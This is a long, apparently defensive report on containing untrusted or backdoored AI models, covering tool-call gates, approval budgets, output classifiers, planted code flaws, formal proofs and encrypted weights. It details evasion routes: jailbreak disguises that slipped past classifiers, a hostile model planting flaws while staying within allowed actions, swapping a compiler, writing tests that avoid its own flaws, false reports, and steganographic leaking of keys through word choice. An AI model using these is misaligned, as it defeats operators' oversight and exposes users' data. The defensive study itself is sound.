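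a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A supervising agent with permission to make one payment in the next 30 seconds can pass on at most that permission. The number of further hand-offs allowed, d, falls at every step, so the chain must end. Each agent signs its hand-off, and the gateway checks every link back to the policy engine's original token. Agents can still send each other messages, but these don't grant permissions.

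### AgentCap's results and trusted parts

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases).

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
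| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each of its own steps took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Each test ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the model's written answer, which no gate on tool calls can prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy, which left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. The researchers could see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. A firm that can't predict its tasks as well should expect more gaps or more refusals. AgentCap has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

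The trusted computing base consists of the policy engine, the software that connects AgentCap to the tools, the gateway, the signing keys and the communication channel. The policy and its labels are equally critical, because if whoever writes the policy trusts the wrong source, AgentCap will enforce the bad rule as written.

### Simulating a fully compromised model

Aljumaily and colleagues provide the most direct test of a fully compromised model. They simulated one that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in their collection, with every variation of its arguments. The tasks, tools and gates were working code, but they assumed the model's behaviour. They rated harm from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing an unauthorised file and 10 for leaking confidential data, and counted scores of 8 or more as severe.

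| Defence, with a simulated compromised model | Episodes with an unauthorised action | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Tool allowlist | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Simple argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Task-bound permissions | 23% | 0% | 0.7 |

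Simple checks admitted nine fewer variants than the allowlist but gave no extra protection here, because a model that tries every variant needs only one that works.

The researchers separately ran two real open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 13 tasks. Neither model's weights had been tampered with. The attacks were instructions hidden in material that the models read, and the researchers ran 156 attack episodes for each model and defence.

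| Defence, with real models | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1% | 8% |

With task-bound permissions, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. The gate stopped nearly all of these calls. The attacks that got through all came from one task, where the model wrote a false report to a file it was allowed to write. Hardened checks did no better than simple ones, probably because these attacks didn't use disguised arguments.

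The detector did better than any gate on the larger model, but it was the same model with a different prompt, so a model with hostile weights would be checking itself. The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not adapt to the detector.

The strictest gate also had an advantage, because its permissions matched the list the researchers used to judge which actions were authorised. Its low failure rate is therefore partly a result of the test's design. To measure the effect of gaps in the policy, they included each rule with a set probability. Average harm from the simulated compromised model rose from 0.7 with a complete policy to 1.6 with 80% of the rules and 3.2 with 60%.

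### Human approval

For actions that a gate can't judge, the operator can ask a person. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and judges each one independently. The probability of approving at least one of n bad requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Bad requests | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 25 | 93% |

A hostile model can keep submitting requests until the reviewer makes a mistake. An approval budget limits this by automatically refusing all requests after a fixed number in one task. With a budget of two, this reviewer would let a bad request through in at most 19% of tasks. But a hostile model can use up the budget and block legitimate requests.

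Reviewers also tire as they handle more requests. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, each earlier request multiplies the chance of catching the next bad one by 0.93, so a reviewer who starts at 90% catches only about 44% after ten requests, before counting fatigue from ordinary work. When this reviewer was the only defence, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. A budget of two reduced that to 37% of episodes, and a budget of one to 17%. With a budget of one, the agent also completed 95.4% of ordinary tasks instead of 99.5%.

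Asking a person to approve only severe actions added nothing to task-bound permissions, because those permissions already blocked every severe attack. Extending review to milder actions after the agent had read untrusted material cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but required roughly one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. These results all depend on an invented reviewer.

Studies of real users give similar reasons for caution. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

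The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among participants who set rules than among those who had to approve each action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, the agent carried out 148 unwanted actions, about 60% of those it attempted, and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148.

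Coding agents produce the same problem on a larger scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

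Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that arises from a sequence of reasonable actions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. Each request is sensible, but the file contains a private key, which publishing exposes. The researchers saw this happen with Claude Haiku 4.5. To help reviewers catch such harm, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing them the combined consequence of the actions as well as the next action.

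Most of the 15 systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve single commands or calls. A system can instead ask for approval of a whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does before asking again about the finished code. This takes fewer prompts, but a gate still has to make sure that the agent follows the plan.

Approval should also apply only to the exact call that the reviewer saw. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) ties each approval to the operation and its arguments, and marks it as used before the tool runs. If the agent edits an email after approval, or tries to send it twice, it has to ask again.

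### Incomplete and overly broad policies

A gate can only enforce the rules it has, and those rules can miss harmful effects if the operator doesn't know everything a tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file but also sends the text's size to an outside server. They analyse a tool's code to find such effects and put small sandboxes around the risky operations. Their prototype handled three test scenarios correctly, but it works only on tools written in Rust and needs the tool's developer to add the sandboxes.

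A policy may also be too broad because it copies a human employee's access. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), engineers at the data company Redpanda, let data owners set the maximum access an agent can have. People who build agents can narrow this access but not extend it. The gate also filters what tools return, so it can hide confidential fields from the model.

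Failures, such as protected data reaching the model or a forbidden change going through, occurred in 57.6% of trials when agents had only written rules in their prompts, and in 0.2% when they also had the gate. Written rules alone were much better at keeping secrets out of the model's final answer than at keeping them from reaching the model.

One agent couldn't see an email field, but the gate still let it filter records by that field. The agent learned parts of the addresses by trying different filters and counting the results.

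Fixing a policy can introduce new errors. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues consider a task that may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists a single-use permission for B, then one for A, and the gate applies the first one that matches. If the operator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves none for B. The agent then can't finish the task, but it can delete A a second time.

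### Lost usefulness and the work of writing policies

Agents often finish less work under stricter rules. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, agents completed 79.1% of requests without the gate and 60.9% with it. The drop would be smaller for ordinary work, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the gate was supposed to refuse or hold. On the five tasks that did not call for the gate to intervene, agents with the gate completed 90%.

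Adam and colleagues describe writing security rules by hand as laborious and a job for experts, so several systems use a language model to write them. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested four of these systems on 15 open-weight models, using each agent's own model to write its restrictions. They compared the four systems with CapLite, which doesn't let the model write any security rules.

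| System | What the model writes | Models with at least one successful attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 15 | 2,322 | 50.2% |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 14 | 676 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | A plan of linked tool calls | 13 | 435 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist | 11 | 214 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | A program, which runs under fixed rules | 3 | 20 | 27.2% |
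| CapLite | A plan, but no security rules | 0 | 0 | 29.0% |

Mistakes in permissions let attacks through, while mistakes in CaMeL's programs mostly kept the task from being completed. With one model, 68% of the programs failed to run. Larger models didn't write better rules. In the Qwen3 family, attacks against Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest.

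CapLite derives its rules from the tools' names and descriptions, so no one has to write a policy. The model plans all its changes before reading any outside material. Ordinary code then allows a change only if its recipient, amount, file or other target appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. Under attack, agents' task completion rate was 21 percentage points lower with CapLite than with no defence. Most of the failures were caused by the small models' poor planning.

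### Formally verified gates

Some researchers use Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to reduce errors in policies and gates. In *Tether* (2026), the operator states a property that must always hold, such as secret data never reaching the agent. A language model then tries to prove that the policy guarantees this property for any sequence of actions, or to find a sequence that violates it. Lean accepts only valid proofs, even if the model is unreliable.

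*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for small models that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, unprotected agents made at least 33 forbidden calls. Agents behind the gate made none and completed about as many tasks.

Agenra checks calls with a core program, and its developers have proved that program's important properties. The Python code around it, including the part that runs approved calls, is unproved and must be trusted. The proofs also don't cover rules that the operator forgot to write. In one test, the agent was supposed to send only the public version of a report. The original policy checked that the text was public and the recipient correct, but not that the text came from the right report. The researchers later found five recorded calls that would have passed even though their text came from the wrong report, and a simple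 handwritten gate refused all five.

### When the model is hostile from the start

Most of these tests used ordinary models and prompt injection, not hostile weights. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a gate receives the same call either way, so it will refuse a call with an unauthorised bank account number whether the number came from a backdoor or an email. Limits on tools, servers, branches, amounts and numbers of calls carry over in full to hostile weights, unlike protections that depend on the model's cooperation, such as prompt instructions or training to resist injection.

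Provenance checks still work when the weights are untrusted, but only if they require values to come from a trusted source. A backdoored model could have the attacker's account number stored in its weights, so the number might not appear anywhere in the model's input. A rule that blocks values found only in untrusted text would then miss it, while requiring the value to appear in the user's request or on a trusted list would catch it.

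Extra review after the agent reads untrusted material can fail for the same reason. A backdoor that activates on a certain date needs no outside text, so nothing would trigger the review. When Aljumaily and colleagues turned off the review trigger in their simulation, average harm from the compromised model returned to 0.69, the same as with no reviewer.

The operator also has to consider which decisions the system leaves to the model. AgentCap lets the model state its own purpose, so a hostile model will choose one that the policy allows. CapLite fixes its plan early to protect it from injected text, but a hostile model would write a harmful plan itself. The model still couldn't use a recipient or file that the user hadn't mentioned or confirmed. If the model writes its own permissions, as with Progent, little protection remains.

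A model could keep its trust score high and give a reviewer nothing to notice by avoiding calls that would be refused. In the firm's case, it could write a security flaw into the code and then make the one push that the gate allows, to the right branch of the right repository.

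## Harm carried by the model's own output

The firm can tightly restrict commands, connections and tool calls, but it has to let the model's answer out, because the answer is the reason for running the model. Even if the sandbox never fails, the answer can give a user dangerous knowledge, contain a flaw that does damage when a person or program relies on it, or contain stolen data hidden in ordinary-looking text.

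### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Suppose a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for the public, and a customer asks how to make a chemical weapon. The model can answer from what it learned in training, without a file, a network connection or a tool call, so limits on execution can't block the answer. The company's only direct defence outside the weights is an output filter, which stops answers that look harmful.

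*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter made of two classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One checks the customer's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. The developers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate training examples.

That system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also found two ways around it:

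- An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking program, then tell the model to assemble and answer it. The prompt classifier often missed the question in this form.
- An attacker could tell the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier had not seen the prompt, so it didn't know what the words stood for.

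Disguises like these can make the model less useful to the attacker. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

The replacement system judges the answer together with the prompt, and works in stages to save computing power:

1. As the model produces each token, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a harm score.
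2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so a single alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer.
3. If the average is too high, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the result is above a threshold, it blocks the answer.

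The probe takes very little compute because the model has already calculated the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

To test the filters, participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

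| Filter | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

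No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of effort. The comparison with the first row is less certain than it looks, because the final system faced far fewer attempts. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Outside the main test, expert attackers using automated tools and considerable effort found a method that worked on all the questions against the third system.

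A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000. Scientists and students probably get a disproportionate share of the mistaken refusals, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The 3.5% in the table is relative to earlier filters, not to the cost of running the model.

Hostile weights could make the probe less reliable. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and a supplier might be able to train a model whose activations look harmless even when its answer is harmful. A separate classifier reads only the text, so it doesn't depend on the model's activations. Both filters work only while the model stays on the cloud company's servers, since anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filters out.

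### Code with planted flaws

Filters like these screen for dangerous subjects, so they would not flag a missing password check in an ordinary web application. The gate on tool calls would not flag it either, and the code would then run on customers' machines.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, writes worse code under certain conditions. The researchers ran the raw weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

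The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each combination to each model five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model rate the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

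In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administration panel, but nothing checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. The site had severe flaws in every repetition, and in 35% of them it stored passwords insecurely. When the researchers made a similar request for a football fan club, the flaws were much milder.

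Several explanations are possible:

- **Deliberate sabotage.** Someone may have trained the model to write unsafe code for these groups. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely.
- **A side effect of political training.** Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training for this may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike finds this plausible but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The model also refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, which suggests that training did affect how it handles the subject.
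- **Measurement error.** The rating model was right about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked. It might have judged code for politically sensitive customers more harshly. Each description also had only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, about 20 more than the 19% rate would give. The largest of 121 results is likely to be partly luck. Chance is a weaker explanation for the website, where the flaws recurred each time.

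The 19% of answers that were vulnerable without a trigger matter to the firm as much as the increase, because at that rate a planted flaw would be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. Researchers have also trained models to insert flaws on purpose, but the firm has to find and fix flaws whatever their cause.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code may not be enough. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a backdoor in one:

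1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password known to the attacker.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source code once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

In Ken Thompson's compiler attack, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one contains the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. He traced the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system.

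Like a compiled program, weights can hold a hidden rule that appears in nothing a person can read. The model's output is easier to check, because the firm can read the source code that the model writes. But reading the source only helps if the tools that build the product can be trusted. The model can run shell commands in the sandbox, so it could replace the compiler there with one that adds a flaw after the reviewer has approved the source. The firm should therefore build its releases in a fresh environment that the model has never used, with a compiler from a trusted supplier.

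### Review and testing

The simplest defence is to have an engineer read every change before it reaches customers. The engineer should look hardest at code that handles passwords, permissions and input from strangers, because a small omission there can expose everything. A model from a different supplier can screen the changes first. Such a screen can find many flaws, as CrowdStrike's rating model did, although probably nobody had tried to hide those flaws.

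Tests can catch a flaw only if they trigger it. A model that plants a flaw can also write tests that avoid it, so someone else should write the tests for important security rules. A test that tried to open the administration panel without logging in would have caught the flaw in the Uyghur website, but no reasonable number of tests would find a backdoor that waits for a secret phrase.

The firm also needs to guard against false reports. If the model writes that all tests passed, the engineer should check the test runner's own record, which the model must not be able to change. Advice is harder to verify. If the model recommends an old encryption method and gives a convincing reason, no program can reliably tell whether the recommendation is sound, so the engineer has to consult a source that doesn't depend on the model. The false report in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests caused harm in a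 similar way. It got past the strictest gate because the gate checked where the model wrote, not whether the text was true.

### What machine-checked proofs establish

A proof can cover every input, unlike a test, which tries only some. As with the Lean proofs for policies and gates, a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes in writing a proof therefore do no harm. This makes proofs attractive for untrusted weights, because even if a hostile model writes the proof, the firm has to trust only the small checker and the statement it checks.

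Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. They compiled each test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Software then generated a precise statement that the program would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the Rocq proof checker verified it, so nobody needs to read it. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests.

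When Claude found a real bug, it fixed the library and proved the fixed version. It found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably miss because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A model could also make a proof easy by removing code that might crash, so the project penalised changes to the libraries and recorded them for review.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these proofs don't cover every use of a library, using the example of a library that reads data in chunks. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain for the second request, but the library compares the request with the total of 64, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

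They solve this by replacing the fuzz test with a program that can make any permitted sequence of calls. A proof about that program would cover everyone who uses the library correctly. Such proofs are harder because the sequences can be any length. The researchers have published programs for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

A program can also be unsafe without crashing. The Uyghur website ran normally while letting anyone into its administration panel. To rule that out, the firm would have to prove a different statement, such as "only a logged-in administrator can open this page". Someone has to write that statement correctly, and it shouldn't be the untrusted model.

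*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that made a false claim provable by mistranslating it into code. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct answer is 45. The model's version specified that x was a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the starting assumption could never be true. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of a system's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid code, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. These errors were accidental, but a hostile model could make the same kind of change on purpose, and the checker would accept the proof.

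The statement is easiest to get right when people already agree on what the code should do. The same Anthropic project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Most of the firm's product has no such standard, so its engineers would have to write the rules themselves. They could start with a few of the most important ones, such as who may read customer data.

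A proof also depends on its description of the computer. The October proofs assume a RISC-V processor and a program that does one thing at a time, while many servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers the machine code, so it would expose a flaw added by Thompson's compiler if the flaw broke the proved rule. It still assumes that the processor works as described, and Thompson warned that an attacker could also hide a backdoor in the processor.

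Errors outside what a proof covers can cause problems even when the proof is sound. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

### Secrets hidden in ordinary text

The firm's model could also send out data through its answers. This would be a covert channel like those Lampson described, but the model would signal through its choice of words instead of the load on the machine.

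At many points in a text, several words would do equally well. Suppose the attacker trains the model to treat "large" as 0 and "big" as 1, with similar pairs for hundreds of other words. The model can then encode a secret in its word choices, one bit at a time. Every sentence still makes sense, and only someone who knows the pairs can recover the message.

An access key might be 256 bits long. If the model hides one bit in every ten tokens, it needs 256 × 10 = 2,560 tokens, or about four pages of text. It could put them all in one long document or spread them over 20 descriptions of code changes, each 128 tokens long. If the firm publishes those descriptions, the attacker can read them even though the sandbox and proxy have worked correctly.

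Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary text. The receiver recovered the secrets with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% after combining three answers. Human readers had difficulty telling the texts from normal ones. If 87% is the share of secrets that arrived complete, a 256-bit key sent in eight parts would arrive intact about a third of the time (0.87⁸ ≈ 0.33), or about 78% of the time at 97% per part.

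The channel is too slow for large amounts of data. One megabyte of source code is about 8 million bits, so at the same rate it would take 80 million tokens, or fewer if the model could compress it first. The firm should worry most about keys, passwords and short facts such as a customer's name.

Many companies scan outgoing text for known keys. A scan can catch a key in plain form or a common encoding, but it would miss one spelled out in word choices. The Anthropic filter that reads the prompt along with the answer wouldn't help much either, because with a backdoor the code is in the weights, not the prompt. Matsuoka concludes that inspecting the language of an answer cannot guarantee that the answer contains no secret.

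### Narrow formats and limits on volume

The operator can reduce the space for hidden data by restricting what the model may output. If an answer must be one of N options, it can carry at most log₂ N bits. The table applies this limit to a 256-bit key and uses the earlier rate of one bit per ten tokens for free text.

| Permitted answer | Hidden bits per answer | Answers needed to send the key |
|---|---|---|
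| Yes or no | 1 | 256 |
| One of 16 labels | 4 | 64 |
| A whole number from 0 to 1,023 | 10 | 26 |
| 500 tokens of free text | 50 | 6 |

A program outside the model has to enforce the format and discard any output that doesn't fit it. The program should also release answers at regular intervals, or the model might send data through their timing. An answer used entirely to send data would be useless for its real purpose, so a model could avoid notice only by sending less than the table allows.

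Limiting the volume of output slows the leak but doesn't stop it. At 500 tokens of free text a day, the model would take six days to leak the key. If the firm replaced the key every day, the attacker would never have a complete key that still worked. This combination doesn't protect information that stays valuable, such as a medical record.

The firm can't limit its coding model to yes-or-no answers, because it needs the model to write code. Running the code through a formatting program would remove any message hidden in the spacing, but not one hidden in names or comments. Having a trusted model rewrite the code would disrupt more of the hidden message, but could introduce errors.

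Narrow output formats suit smaller jobs, such as sorting customer complaints into 16 categories. The model can read the private details in each complaint but send out at most four bits about it, although it can still choose the wrong category. For the coding work, keeping keys and customer records out of the sandbox protects the firm better, because the model then has fewer secrets to hide in its code.

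## When the person running the model is the adversary

A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home to write phishing messages can leave out any filter or logging program that the developer released with it. Casper and colleagues call such safeguards "trivial" to disable but still consider them valuable to release with a model, and an honest operator may well leave them on.

Hiding the weights inside a program that always runs the filter wouldn't help much. The program has to put the weights in memory to compute with them, and the owner of a machine can normally read its memory. To restrain a hostile operator, someone else has to control the machine or something else the operator needs.

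### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer who regrets releasing a model can delete the original files but not other people's copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows how far such copies spread. It found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose trained-in refusals someone had deliberately removed. Users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each modified model.

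Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but this doesn't affect copies on other accounts, other sites or people's own computers. The counts are approximate because the researchers used a language model to sort the candidate pages.

Removing a model's refusals used to take some knowledge of how models work internally. In late 2025 somebody published a tool that does it with one command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

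10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The researchers classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

### Hosting companies and employers

A wrapper works again when users send requests to a model on somebody else's machine. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already operate on their services:

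- They link each request to an account and count its tokens. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google for 90, although OpenAI also offers an option with no retention.
- They filter prompts and answers.
- They limit how many requests an account can make.
- They can slow, suspend or close an account.

A company that hosts open-weight models can do the same. But a business that builds on a hosted model may control part of the wrapper. For example, OpenAI offers a moderation service that a customer's software has to call separately, so a hostile customer would not call it.

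A user refused by one host can look for another, which can offer the same model without the filter because the weights are public. Venice.ai, a commercial service, offers uncensored models alongside mainstream ones. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned one of them, a modified Mistral model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%. Some networks split a single request among strangers' computers, so no one company sees all of it.

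The user can also run the model at home, where nobody else keeps a log. About 41% of the models 10a Labs found have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and consumer graphics cards. Hosts therefore have the most influence over models too large for that hardware.

An employer has one advantage, which is that an employee can get the same weights elsewhere but not the company's customer records, source code or access keys. If those are available only through the company's wrapper, the employee gains little by running the model on a laptop instead. The wrapper then protects the company's data, but it doesn't stop the employee from using the model to harm people outside the company.

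### Encrypted weights

A developer could let an operator run the weights without being able to read them. The trusted execution environments described earlier make this possible in principle. The sequence below combines the key delivery in *Amulet* (2025) with the processor checks that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe, and adds an output filter:

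1. **Packaging.** The developer encrypts the weights and publishes them. The developer also publishes a software image that contains the inference program and the filter, and records the image's hash.
2. **Starting up.** The operator starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, with the graphics processor in its own protected mode.
3. **Attestation.** The main processor signs a statement of the image's hash, and the graphics processor signs a report on its own state. The virtual machine sends both to the developer's key server.
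4. **Key release.** The server checks the signatures and the hash. If they are correct, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
5. **Decryption.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the graphics processor over an encrypted link.
6. **Inference.** Prompts go in, and answers come out through the filter.

Although the operator controls the computer, they no longer control the wrapper, because removing the filter changes the hash and the server then withholds the key.

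On many devices, the graphics processor has no protected mode. *Amulet* decrypts the weights in the main processor's trusted environment, scrambles them, and gives the graphics processor only the scrambled version. The trusted environment also disguises the input and converts the result back.

Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's newer graphics processors encrypt the weights in their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted and that the later B100 encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026) maintains that both generations store the weights unencrypted and only control which software can read them. The difference matters if the operator can access the memory hardware directly.

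### The cost of running encrypted models

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one processor, tuned software | under 1% |
| Inference on four processors, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight processors, tuned software | about 3% |
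| Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight processors | 10–13% |

Standard software is slow because it sends the graphics processor many small instructions. Each one crosses an encrypted channel, which raises the time it takes from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test, a program sent about 181 instructions separately for each step of text generation, and protection increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program sent the whole step as a single recorded sequence, protection increased the time only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

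The researchers did not measure start-up and attestation time or test whether the protection is secure. Their speed results broadly agree with earlier ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the overhead on NVIDIA's protected processors is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from using encrypted weights.

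### Attacks on trusted hardware

The key server depends entirely on attestation. If an operator can forge the signed statement, the server will send the key to a machine whose memory the operator can read.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between an Intel processor and its memory modules to observe the encrypted data passing between them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, as long as the encryption key stays the same. The researchers used the resulting repeated patterns to work out a secret key that the processor uses for attestation.

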